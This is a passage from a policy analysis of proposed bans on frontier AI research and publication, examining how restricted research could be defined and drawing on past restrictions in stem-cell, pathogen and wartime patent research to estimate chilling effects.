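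Other tests have mixed results. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) reports on PostTrainBench, which scores how well an AI agent can improve an openly available model through further training. The best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 23.2% in March 2026 and 44.7% in August. With extra compute, the August system trained models that did better overall than a small Qwen model tuned by human developers. An agent can score well by applying published methods skillfully, so the result doesn't show that AI invents new ones. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that such abilities are also getting harder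 to measure.

Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, argued in a talk released on November 13, 2026, that secrecy will be a less effective defense than it used to be. According to Head Topics' Japanese summary, *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない*, he reasoned that once AI can do research, a company or a state can rediscover a secret technique without stealing it, and that AI has already reached some unpublished scientific findings on its own.

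Achiam's argument is strongest where results are easy to check. An AI system that finds a proof can verify it by computer, but one that proposes a hundred training methods still has to test them, and the best may look ordinary in a small experiment. A competitor with good AI and thousands of chips could probably rediscover a secret method much faster than is possible today. Someone with 16 H100s would get plenty of suggestions but have trouble choosing among them, except in areas such as post-training, where small experiments may be enough.

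### What a ban on publishing would do

Suppose a share s of a developer's algorithmic gains comes from outside publications. If those publications stopped and the developer rediscovered nothing, its yearly efficiency gain would fall from g to

g^(1 − s).

The table applies this to the usual estimate of 3x a year. It counts all innovations equally, as Barnett did.

| Outside publications that stop | Share s | Gain per year | Gain over three years |
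|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3x | 27x |
| University work only (7 of Barnett's 36 innovations) | 0.19 | 2.4x | 14x |
| Half of what the developer uses | 0.5 | 1.7x | 5.2x |
| All outside work, for a developer like DeepSeek (12 of 17 innovations) | 0.71 | 1.4x | 2.6x |

A company like DeepSeek could therefore lose a great deal. The actual loss would be smaller than these figures suggest, because a developer would rediscover some of the missing methods and hire people who knew others. OpenAI's and Anthropic's values of s are not public. If most of the relevant research now happens inside the leading laboratories, and each learns little from the others' publications, their s is probably low and they would lose little from the ban.

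AI companies' own progress may also be speeding up. If AI doubled the pace at which a company found its own improvements, that would make up for losing half its ideas. METR's estimate covers the overall improvement of models, not just algorithms, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that faster internal research could make up for a modest loss of outside ideas within a year or two.

A publication ban would leave all existing papers available, and developers could keep using the ideas in them to train models at larger scale without reading anything new.

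The ban would mainly slow companies that release open models, start-ups without famous researchers, and universities. Supporters may consider this worthwhile, because a method could reach people with small, unmonitored clusters through these groups. Before the atomic bomb was built, the physicist Edward Teller and others similarly proposed continuing research on nuclear fission but keeping the results from the Nazis. Aschenbrenner's essay retells the story, including Niels Bohr's reply that secrecy must never enter physics. Teller wanted to stay ahead of an enemy, and secrecy could help him do that without slowing his own side. A government that wants to slow the leading AI companies themselves would need a different policy.

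The case that a publication ban would slow frontier AI therefore looks weak. It would be stronger if leading companies still depended on universities for rare, important ideas such as a new network design. Barnett's list doesn't rule this out, because it shows how many ideas came from each source, not how important each one is. But companies produced both the transformer and the Chinchilla advice on balancing model size against data.

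### What a ban on the research would do

A ban on doing the research would also apply to the private work of the few leading companies. Scher expects prison sentences, social stigma and the withdrawal of investment to cut frontier AI research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is.

If progress fell in proportion to effort, cutting research effort by 90% would reduce an efficiency gain of 3x a year to about 12% a year. The compute needed for a given capability would then take 42 years to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, instead of the 4.2 years it would take without a ban. Progress would probably fall by less than effort, because a large research community duplicates work and tries many poor ideas. If progress depended on the square root of effort, the same fall in compute would take about 13 years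 with a 90% cut in effort and 42 years with a 99% cut.

A compute cap would strengthen the effect of a publication ban by preventing the remaining researchers from testing ideas in the largest runs. Barnett's results suggest that a cap alone would not be enough, since people can invent valuable methods using only a few chips. He argues for combining caps with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

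Automated research is the main reason this estimate could be wrong. Scher's figure measures how much research continues, and AI could let the few people who break the law do far more research. If it made each researcher ten times as productive, a tenth of them could do as much as all of them did before. AI systems that do research are also easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they run on ordinary computers. They would still need chips for experiments, and a group in hiding could not easily use thousands of chips. A research ban would therefore probably slow frontier AI considerably if governments enforced it while progress still depended on people and large clusters. It would probably have less effect once a small group with a capable model could do the work.

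## Where the boundary of restricted research would fall

A research ban can slow AI only if researchers can tell which work to stop. The scope of the MIRI agreement's ban differs across three descriptions. In a seminar talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher, who helped produce the agreement, put the rule as "you're not allowed to do AI research". Under the agreement's commentary, the ban would cover any gain in capability or training efficiency, but under Article VIII it would cover only significant or dramatic gains.

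Tsvi Benson-Tilsen raised the problem with the drafters in November 2025. In a 2024 post, *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, he had asked how a law could define AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that performs at human level across all cognitive tasks) or an attempt to create it. As he understood the MIRI agreement, a committee would decide what counts as AGI research, and the agreement would ban whatever the committee chose. He wanted a category that governments would accept and that covered most or all AGI research, and he offered several candidates, which he called bad ideas meant to prompt better ones. One of the drafters replied that they did not have good answers about the details of Article VIII and would probably spend a couple of months on the question.

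MIRI does not seem to have published a fuller definition of restricted research since. Scher's June 2026 paper on verification calls the choice of which research to restrict "out of scope". Regulators could base the boundary on the subject of the work, the author's purpose, the size of the experiment or the measured effect on what AI can do.

### Subject

A regulator could publish a list of forbidden topics, such as network designs and optimizers for general AI. The draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes closest to this. The main advantage of a list is that a researcher can usually tell before she starts whether her topic is on it. Scher assumes something similar when he describes software that would screen code at AI companies. His example of a violation is code that "implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research". A reviewer applying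 that test would not have to judge whether the algorithm was any good.

The list would also cover the work of people who have no interest in general AI, because they use the same optimizers and network designs. It would omit any method its drafters did not foresee. The book's definition leaves out methods that do not change a model's weights, so it would probably not cover software that gets much better answers from an existing model by having many copies check one another's work.

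Benson-Tilsen suggested describing the forbidden subject more abstractly. Training is a search through an enormous number of possible programs for one that does well. A law could forbid searches over spaces that contain very many different algorithms, along with methods that make such searches faster. Researchers could not evade this rule by renaming a project. But even a fairly small neural network can represent a wide range of programs, so regulators would need a way to measure when a space contains too much variety, and he did not offer one.

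### Purpose

Benson-Tilsen also suggested requiring researchers to declare the specific task they want to solve. Protein interactions or self-driving cars would be acceptable, but predicting text would be too broad. He suggested that they also explain why the research looks promising, using reasons that come from the task itself. For example, a chemist might say that her network respects the symmetries of molecules, a property that doesn't help a chatbot.

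Researchers know their own purpose from the start, so an honest one can apply this test easily. But it is unfair to theorists, because a mathematician who wants to understand why training works at all has no application to declare. AI companies could always find an application, and inspectors would have to decide whether to believe them.

Article II of the draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids that problem for large projects. Officials would presume that anyone who develops AI without authorization and beyond the training limits is aiming at superintelligence, so they would not need to prove intent. The presumption does not cover small experiments, where most disputes over purpose would arise.

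A researcher's sincere purpose is also a poor guide to how a method will later be used. In 2017, the transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. Machine translation would ordinarily count as a specific application, so under the MIRI agreement they could have claimed the exemption for work that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". They also tested the design on English grammar and wrote that they planned to extend it to images, audio and video. An alert reviewer might have noticed this, but many papers end with similar plans. The next year, OpenAI used the same design for the first GPT model, which it trained to predict ordinary text.

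A reviewer in 2017 could not have known from the translation results alone that the design would become the basis of general AI. If reviewers refuse the exemption whenever a method might work elsewhere, few new methods will qualify, but if they grant it until somebody demonstrates the wider use, the method will already have been published by then.

### Scale

A limit on the size of experiments is the easiest rule to state and check. An author who plans to train a model with 100 million weights on two billion tokens can calculate beforehand that the run will use about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. The treaties already call for such estimates for larger runs. Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires states to report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, with the expected compute and all the training code.

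In his talk, Scher described one possible rule for chips that would let owners run existing models and do small experiments but not large training runs. Extending that rule to research would protect nearly all students and most academics. But even a limit of 10^21 FLOP would have allowed the transformer and about half of the innovations Barnett studied. A scale limit would also stop a weather service from training a large forecasting model with well-known methods.

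Regulators would have to decide what counts as one experiment. Suppose the limit is 10^21 FLOP and a laboratory trains fifty models at 10^20 each to compare designs. Each run is legal, but together they use five times the limit. Applying the limit to the whole project would prevent this, though a laboratory could then label the work as five projects, each within the limit.

A scale limit might work better in the future than it would have in the past. If useful ideas keep getting more expensive to develop, a fixed limit would cover more of them each year without restricting small experiments.

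### Measured effect

The drafters care about effects, so a natural rule would test for them. A regulator could train one model with the new method and another without it, and forbid publication if the method saved more than, say, half the compute. In principle, this would allow harmless work on any subject.

The result depends on the size of the test, though. The transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM, for example, was 6.3x in a small experiment and 26x in a larger one. A law that banned any gain above 10x would have allowed the transformer if officials had tested it at the smaller size, but not if they had tested it at the larger one.

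The result of the test also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and his colleagues found that some improvements overlap, so a method can look valuable in an old model and nearly worthless in a current one. An author could therefore pass the test by choosing a strong baseline, which would make her method's gain look small, and a regulator who distrusted her could use a weak one to fail her.

Benson-Tilsen proposed some tests that don't measure compute. In one, officials would ban a system if other researchers could copy it into a different field and it worked well there. In another, borrowed from the study of brain injuries, a system's developer would remove its specialized knowledge and show that it stopped working. In a third, officials would ban a system if a team of testers could get it to do certain listed things. These tests measure more directly whether a method is general, and the first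 would have shown fairly quickly that the transformer is. But many useful and harmless tools also work in more than one field, so that test could ban them too.

Under any of these tests, an author has to run an experiment to find out whether it was allowed. Article IX of the MIRI agreement partly addresses this problem. Each state would set up secure channels where researchers can report accidental discoveries of restricted methods, so that officials could contain them. Reporting after discovery suits a ban on publication better than a ban on research, because the author can still withhold a result once she knows what it is.

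### Eight invented papers

The following papers are made up. The verdicts are based on the wording of the two drafts, and real officials might decide differently. "Restricted" could mean that the author may continue under monitoring or must stop, since neither draft specifies which.

Suppose a graduate student designs a new attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that relates each word to the others. She tests it on a model with 50 million weights, using about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, and the model reaches the usual loss with 20% less compute. The MIRI agreement's article probably doesn't cover her research, because a 20% gain is not dramatic, but it might if the gain grew with scale. The book's draft restricts her research regardless of the size of the gain, because it improves a method that frontier developers use.

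An engineer at a phone company finds a number format that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks a model with three billion weights from 6 gigabytes to 1.5, small enough to run on a phone. The format does not make training more efficient, so the MIRI agreement's wording on training does not apply. Inspectors might still object that people could run capable models where nobody can monitor them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* names the efficiency of "deployment, or use" and so probably covers the format. The exception for methods that leave the weights unchanged does not apply, because rounding changes them.

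A statistician might train 60 small models and fit a scaling law to predict how loss falls with size and data, without proposing a new method. If the curve only confirms what developers already do, neither draft clearly restricts her study. If it shows that they have been using too little data for models of a given size, it could be more useful than most new designs, as the Chinchilla paper was. She would follow the same procedure in both cases and wouldn't know which result she had until she saw the curve. Officials would also need studies like hers to decide how fast to lower a compute cap.

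Suppose a nonprofit builds a filter that removes poor web pages from training data, and a model of the same size then reaches the same score with 30% less text and therefore about 30% less compute. The MIRI agreement probably allows this because the improvement is too small. The book's draft restricts it because data selection is one of the methods the draft covers. Scher acknowledges that governments may find improvements in data hard to define. He suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated text, the models that may produce it, or the subjects the data covers. None of those limits would apply to this filter, because it only removes pages.

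A warehouse robot arm might use a small neural network to recognize boxes and a planner that follows written rules to decide the order in which to move them. The MIRI agreement expressly permits robotics for specific tasks, but the book's draft could restrict a robotics group's work on improving the planner. Article II of the draft counts a system as AI if it performs tasks that require planning or physical action. The planner meets that definition but isn't machine learning, and Article VIII restricts research into any AI paradigm beyond machine learning. The draft would probably not restrict work that improved only the neural network.

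A biology laboratory might invent a network design for very long protein sequences that needs a tenth of the usual compute on proteins but has never been tried on text. The application exemption in the MIRI agreement would protect the laboratory unless the design advances general capabilities, which nobody yet knows. Article VIII of the book's draft has no such exemption and restricts the design if it would improve frontier models, so whether it is restricted depends on an experiment that the biologists had no reason to run and might now be afraid to.

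Both drafts would restrict a start-up's method for training one large model on thirty groups of chips in different cities, connected by ordinary internet lines. The MIRI agreement restricts a method if it would let someone develop ASI outside monitored facilities, so it might not cover a version that worked only for small models. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts all decentralized training, as well as training methods designed for consumer hardware.

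In the last paper, a popular alternative to attention lost its advantage as the models trained with it got larger. The paper contains no improvement, so neither draft appears to forbid publishing it. However, the research was meant to find one, and officials could treat the attempt as restricted research whatever the result. The paper would also be useful to a developer, who could avoid spending money on the same idea.

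| Invented paper | MIRI agreement | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Could the author know beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attention mechanism, small model | Probably allowed | Restricted | Only under the book's draft |
| Number format for phones | Probably allowed | Probably restricted | Mostly |
| Scaling-law study | Depends on the result | Depends on the result | No |
| Data filter | Probably allowed | Restricted | Only under the book's draft |
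| Robot controller with a rule-based planner | Allowed | Probably restricted | Mostly |
| Protein model with a new design | Unclear | Probably restricted | No |
| Training on scattered chips | Restricted if it works at large scale | Restricted | Yes |
| Negative result | Probably allowed | Paper allowed, experiment unclear | No |

The drafts probably give opposite answers on four of the eight papers: the attention mechanism, the phone format, the filter and the robot controller. If the MIRI agreement is interpreted as broadly as in its commentary, it would also restrict the attention mechanism and the filter, and perhaps the phone format. The broader draft often gives a paper's author a clearer answer, but the answer is usually that her work is restricted.

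### The words that decide the cases

Several of these verdicts depend on a few words that the MIRI agreement does not define. One is "significantly", which describes how much a method must increase capability. A method that raises a test score from 90% to 92% adds only two points, but it eliminates a fifth of the errors. Officials and authors could each choose the description that suited them.

"Dramatically" refers to savings in compute, so officials could at least define it with a number. A tenfold threshold would have allowed the transformer, which saved an estimated 7x, although Scher and colleagues use it as their example of a dangerous jump. A twofold threshold would have restricted the transformer but still allowed most of the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, which saved less than 2x each. To stop steady progress, officials would have to set the threshold too low for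 "dramatically" to describe it.

"General-purpose" is hard to define, although the difference between a chatbot and a chess program seems clear. A model that only predicts text can translate, write code and answer medical questions, yet its developer can truthfully say that it does one thing. Counting the tasks a model can do doesn't help much, because the count depends on how finely the examiner divides them. The term also describes finished systems, and a researcher who designs a new optimizer may not be building one.

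Both texts use the phrase "materially advance toward ASI". Applying it requires judging how far a piece of work moves the field toward a system that no one has built. *Article I* in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies forbids activities that materially advance toward ASI because of "the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI". That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it also means that officials can't measure the remaining distance. Neither text explains whether to judge a paper alone or together with others like it. If many small improvements add up to a material advance, the law would have to make clear to each researcher whether her own improvement was legal.

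### Defining a ban by its outcome

In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* (2025), Katalina Hernández objects to the many proposed AGI bans that would prohibit whatever could lead to human extinction. She argues that if the outcome defines the offense, nobody can prove it until it is too late to enforce the ban. In her view, the law should instead forbid specific conditions that come before the outcome, and impose liability regardless of the developer's intent.

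Her model is nuclear arms control, where inspectors work with figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or a missile range of 300 kilometers with a 500-kilogram payload. She offers illustrative thresholds for AI systems' ability to copy themselves without help, acquire resources at scale or deceive people systematically. If the people worried about AI don't define such thresholds, she expects legislators to choose something easy to measure, probably compute, and company lawyers to find ways around it. She compares this to multinationals legally avoiding most of a tax.

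Benson-Tilsen asked whether vague definitions are such a problem, since courts use them all the time. Hernández answers that society can survive a wrong verdict on whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about AGI. She also expects an AGI ban to resemble the European Union's AI Act, which relies mostly on fines that companies may treat as a business expense. Prison sentences, which Scher thinks states might impose for restricted research, would weaken her argument about fines.

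One reader objected that most of the proposals Hernández had in mind already use limits on compute or chips. Hernández conceded that her claim had been too broad and was mainly true of advocacy. The MIRI agreement sets precise limits on training runs and chip clusters. Her criticism applies better to the agreement's article on research, where restrictions don't depend on a catastrophe happening first but do depend on how far a method leads "toward superintelligent performance".

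Another reader warned that a precise rule can still cover the wrong things. He gave the example of the American ban on assault weapons, which listed models and features but, in his view, left equally deadly hunting rifles on sale. He would rather have the leaders of the United States and China issue a long list of forbidden activities and add that any new route to superintelligence is also forbidden. Hernández thought this approach would make the ban fail, because company lawyers work from the written text. A third reader suggested starting with a deliberately overbroad definition and narrowing it as knowledge improves, since every year spent looking for the right one brings the danger closer.

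Hernández's alternative would help more with models than with papers, because an official can test whether a trained model copies itself, but an optimizer has no abilities to test until someone trains a model with it. Scher proposes a similar rule for models, under which no more than 5% of the training data could be computer code and the model would have to score below a set level on tests of AI research skill. Developers could check both before release, although he notes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Regulators still lack a comparable criterion for research. The best candidates are probably the size of the experiment, which would miss too much research, and whether the work concerns decentralized training, which regulators can define by what it allows people to do.

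### Leaving the boundary to a standing body

Scher and colleagues think any list of restricted research would go out of date, so they leave the boundary to the Research Controls division, which they compare to the American agency that makes everyday decisions about which nuclear information is secret. Each country would also have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighboring fields and tells them where the boundary lies.

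This answers much of the criticism so far. The student with the attention mechanism could ask the division. If the division published its answers, later students could rely on them, and the vague words would become clearer over time, as vague words in other laws do. The division could also correct its mistakes, whereas mistakes in a treaty's fixed definitions would be hard to correct.

The number of questions would be large but manageable. If the division spent one working day on each of the 21,000 papers that NeurIPS received in 2025, it would need about 95 full-time reviewers. It would receive more questions than that, because researchers need an answer before they start a project, and many projects never become papers. Still, an international agency could employ several hundred people, and Scher expects software to do part of the work.

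Delay is a more serious difficulty, because machine learning researchers can go from an idea to a public paper in a few months, and Article VIII sets no deadline for the division to reply. A student may lose her topic if she waits half a year for an answer, but she takes a legal risk if she goes ahead without one. The answer can also change overnight under the emergency procedure that MIRI describes. Researchers might not want to spend three years on work that could be forbidden so easily, even though their laboratory could survive a thirty-day interruption.

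Scher's proposal to register research plans in advance would give authors more protection. If officials approved research that turned out to be dangerous, the error would be theirs, and anyone who avoided registration would have trouble claiming ignorance. He intends registration for organizations and researchers likely to do restricted work, so it would not cover most students. Officials would also have to judge the research from its plan, and the plans for the scaling-law study and the protein model would not show whether the work would turn out to be dangerous.

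The division could use its discretion to restrict too little or too much. Benson-Tilsen was mostly worried that it would be too lenient. He expected heavy pressure for fewer restrictions, and thought a committee that had given in could easily pretend its boundary was still a good one. He asked for examples of institutions that had developed unclear policies well under strong pressure. Scher recognizes the opposite danger, that officials might use the measures to suppress legitimate research, or damage unrestricted work through poor implementation. The MIRI agreement gives the United States and China a veto each, so either could keep a restriction it found useful even if everyone else considered it a mistake.

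The draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives more countries a say, since under Article III all member states elect the council that approves changes. That makes it harder for one government to keep a bad rule in place, but the rule is no clearer to authors.

The drafters could improve either arrangement, without solving the problem of definition, by requiring the division to answer within a month, publish its reasons and treat its own silence as permission. An author would then at least know when she could start. But a company could submit a dangerous project among hundreds of routine ones and hope that the month ran out before the division reviewed it.

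## What restrictions in other sciences did to neighbouring research

A student who can't tell whether a ban covers her new optimizer may pick another topic. If many people do the same, the ban also stops research that it doesn't forbid. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful work because they fear that officials will find it unlawful. No country has banned research on machine learning algorithms, so the evidence comes from what happened after governments restricted stem-cell research, dangerous microbes, wartime inventions and contact with foreign scientists.

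Restrictions can reduce research in four ways. A government can prohibit an activity or refuse to fund it. It can make legal work more expensive by requiring security measures, separate equipment or paperwork. If a rule is unclear or its enforcement is unpredictable, people may avoid legal work out of fear. Finally, people whose own work is not restricted may lose access to results they would have built on. Most restrictions work in several of these ways at once, which makes the effects hard to separate.

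### Direct prohibition

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. A University of Wisconsin laboratory first isolated them in 1998, and the work was controversial because the cells come from embryos. In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing cell lines, but not on new ones. Scientists could still study new lines with private or state money.

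In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted how many later papers cited 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells each year, counting papers from the United States and the rest of the world separately. American research might have fallen behind for other reasons, such as the growth of science in Asia, so they did the same for 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field also began to grow quickly in 1998 and faced no new restriction.

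After allowing for the trend in RNA interference, American follow-on work fell by 51% in 2001 relative to work abroad. It was 59% lower in 2002–03 and 29% lower in 2004–07, though the gap was no longer statistically significant in 2007 alone. Some other countries were investing more in the field during these years, so the figures don't show how many papers the policy prevented.

Researchers with money and contacts recovered best. The 25 top-ranked American universities lost about a third of their expected output over the whole period, while other American institutions lost 46%. The top universities had recovered almost completely from 2004 onward, partly because they could find donors. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute, founded in 2004, had received about $50 million by 2006. Papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues declined in 2001 but not afterward.

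Furman and colleagues also tracked 93 early papers on adult and animal stem cells, which the policy did not restrict. They expected some scientists to move into this work. If many had, the American share should have grown, but it declined modestly from 2003. The policy may not have caused this decline, because the American share of RNA interference research also fell in later years. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that the nearest neighboring field suffered, and no clear evidence that it gained.

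American inventors faced a stricter prohibition during the Second World War, when the US Patent Office ordered them to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. Recipients of an order could not disclose the invention, obtain a patent or appeal, and they risked up to two years in prison for violating it. The government lifted nearly all the orders in November 1945.

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) compared firms by the share of their wartime patent applications that the government had made secret. The main comparison covered firms that had patented before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order. Firms with a higher share were more likely to stop patenting in the affected technologies, and the difference lasted until at least 1960, fifteen years after the orders ended. It came mainly from small firms and firms without government research contracts.

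Patent records can't show whether these firms invented less or kept more of their inventions as trade secrets. Gross leans toward the first explanation, arguing that large firms should have reacted most if firms had only changed how they protected inventions.

Sales seem to have recovered faster. Gross searched the catalogs of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy appeared in the catalogs. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogs, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups.

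### The cost of complying

The stem-cell policy also made legal research more expensive. A scientist who used private money for new cell lines had to keep that work separate from federally funded research. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* reports that this meant raising funds and setting up another laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who studied how stem cells become brain cells, said he was limiting his effort in the field because it took time and resources from other work.

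American rules on "select agents", a federal list of dangerous microbes and toxins, offer a better measure of these harms. After someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001 and killed five people, Congress required laboratories that possessed a listed agent to register, secure the agent and put their staff through background checks. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. Their comparison group was research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules did not cover.

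The table uses figures from their study, as Morse (2015) reports them in *Pathogen Security*. The last column is the resulting increase in dollars spent per paper.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7x |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3x |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5x |

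Dias and colleagues concluded that research on the regulated agents had become two to five times as expensive. Dividing by the increase for *Klebsiella* reduces the figures to 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and had helped design the original rules, doubted that they caused the whole increase. The study did not account for changes in the kind of research, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the expense of animal experiments under high containment. Universities were making scientists charge more of their salaries to grants, though that should have affected *Klebsiella* research too. Funding for research on biological weapons also rose sharply after 2001, and a field that suddenly receives much more money often produces fewer papers per dollar for a while.

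By most other measures, the regulated fields grew. After 2002, more researchers published more papers on anthrax and Ebola, more institutions took part, and they collaborated more. Research did not concentrate in a few approved institutions, although some had expected it to. The extra funding probably explains much of this growth, so the study can't isolate the effect of the rules.

Dias and colleagues did find two signs of strain. Authors entered and left research on the listed agents faster than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. Morse suggests that some who left may have been graduate students changing fields after their degrees. Joint papers with foreign scientists also became rarer in anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria. This looks like harm to neighboring work, since the rules mainly covered possession of such bacteria. But the result is odd, because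 paperwork and fear should have affected work with the live bacteria at least as much.

About 40% of select-agent researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. Most of the scientists Dias and colleagues interviewed said that their partnerships had survived, but that transferring organisms and arranging access to laboratories had become slow and tedious.

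The government later reduced part of the burden. The original rules applied the same controls to every listed agent, and an advisory board complained that this made it hard to study the less dangerous ones. A 2010 executive order led officials to choose 13 agents for the strictest security requirements.

### Fear of an unclear rule

The stem-cell figures for 2001 may show the effect of uncertainty without a prohibition. Bush announced his policy in August of that year, and Furman and colleagues estimate that a project took six months to a year to reach publication. Most papers from 2001 must therefore have come from projects that began before anyone knew what the policy would be. Federal grants for this research had not been available earlier either, since the previous administration had invited applications but awarded no money, and the new one put the applications on hold.

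Scientists' expectations had changed, and American follow-on work was already 51% below the level predicted from the comparison. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty, rather than the policy itself, may have discouraged research. The timing does not fit this explanation well either, because some of the missing papers would have come from projects that began before the election was decided in December 2000.

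Researchers may worry about breaking a rule even when it is fairly clear. The select-agent list names each organism, so a scientist usually knows whether the rules apply to her. In a later survey that Morse describes, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, but many feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

Fear played a larger part in recent American investigations of scientists with ties to China. The Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018 to counter Chinese espionage. According to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*, prosecutors charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of Chinese origin, before the department formally ended the program in February 2022. The National Institutes of Health separately investigated whether scientists it funded had failed to report foreign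 ties.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024) found that scholars who had previously collaborated with China published less in the life sciences after the NIH investigations began, and that their publications had less impact overall. Most of the twelve scientists interviewed for the study were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, which directly harmed their research. Most of the twelve had past, existing or planned collaborations with China, so their answers don't represent scientists in general.

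*Presumed Competent*, a study of Asian Americans' careers, cites evidence that scientists of Chinese origin in the United States became less likely to apply for federal grants and that some considered leaving the country. According to *Pandora's Box*, Monica Bertagnolli, then director of the NIH, acknowledged in a statement that government actions had unintentionally created a "difficult climate" for Asian researchers. The head of the Asian American Scholar Forum, which had worked with the NIH on the statement, said that specific written policies would help reduce bias.

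These investigations are good evidence that a few prosecutions can change the behavior of many people who were never charged. They are weaker evidence about how researchers would respond to uncertainty over a technical boundary, such as whether an optimizer counts as restricted, because scientists of Chinese descent feared that investigators would single them out for their background.

### Losing access to other people's results

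A restriction may harm scientists even if it doesn't apply to their own work. When the First World War began in 1914, scientists in the Allied countries lost most of their contact with scientists in the Central Powers (Germany and its partners). After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied the effects of this separation.

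War disrupts science in many ways, so a general fall in output would not have shown much about the effect of losing access to foreign research. Iaria and colleagues therefore compared scientists who had relied on the best research from abroad with those who had relied on the best research from their own country. Both groups lived through the war, but the first lost access to more of the research it used.

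The scientists who had relied on foreign research became less productive relative to the others. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, and fewer of their new terms later appeared in patents. Iaria and colleagues found that productivity fell twice as much for those who relied on the top 1% of research as for those who relied on the top 3%. In a summary covering 1914 to 1926, they also report a steep decline in research good enough for a Nobel Prize nomination.

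Gross looked for a similar effect among the secret wartime patents. NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* explains that he compared secret patents from late in the war, which were kept secret only briefly, with earlier ones kept secret for longer. He could not rely on a comparison with ordinary patents because officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy. On average, later patents cited the secret ones more than 1.5 times as often as others of the same type and year.

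ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), citing an earlier version of Gross's paper, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940. Gross attributes the difference to a missing generation of follow-on inventions. The policy also seems to have kept the information secret, since new technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared elsewhere during the war and their use rose sharply from 1945.

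The 1940 patents lost about 13% of their citations relative to those from 1945. This is much less than American stem-cell research lost at first, but the effect lasted long after the secrecy orders ended. It also affected inventors who had never received an order and may not have known that anything was missing.

### What carries over to machine learning

Unclear legal boundaries would probably matter more in machine learning than they did in microbiology, because a laboratory can check whether it has anthrax, but a student can't look up whether her method would "significantly" increase capabilities. The studies suggest that some people would abandon topics that remain legal, though none measures how many would leave because of a vague technical definition. The changes to the select-agent rules show that a government can narrow a burdensome restriction after seeing its effects.

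Machine learning researchers are also mobile, and mobility helped American stem-cell science recover. Scientists moved to private funding or worked with colleagues in countries with fewer restrictions. The MIRI agreement is meant to close both routes for banned research, since it would cover private research and make each member state enforce the ban. But a researcher whose legal project is wrongly stopped would also have nowhere to take it, so the stem-cell recovery is a poor guide to how her field would fare.

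A researcher could still change topics, as the wartime firms did, but many of those firms had not returned to their old fields by 1960. A halt lasting decades, which Scher and colleagues want, might lead researchers to abandon some lines of lawful research for a generation.

The costs of physical security in other sciences mostly don't apply to machine learning. A statistician training small models has no microbes to lock up or cell lines to keep apart, and would need no license to send her code to a colleague. Her main burden would be the time she spent registering plans and waiting for approval. Groups that need more than 16 H100s would face a heavier burden because they would have to work in monitored facilities.

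The effects of secrecy are harder to predict in machine learning because methods are easy to copy. The Patent Office could stop an invention from spreading because the inventor had submitted it before publication. A machine learning method can reach thousands of people within days and is easy to rediscover, so neighboring fields might lose less than they did in wartime, but the ban would also do less to slow AI. If the ban did keep new methods secret, the findings of Iaria and colleagues suggest that the damage could be greater than the number of withheld papers would indicate. Article VIII targets methods with significant or dramatic effects, and the papers describing them are likely to include many that other researchers need most.

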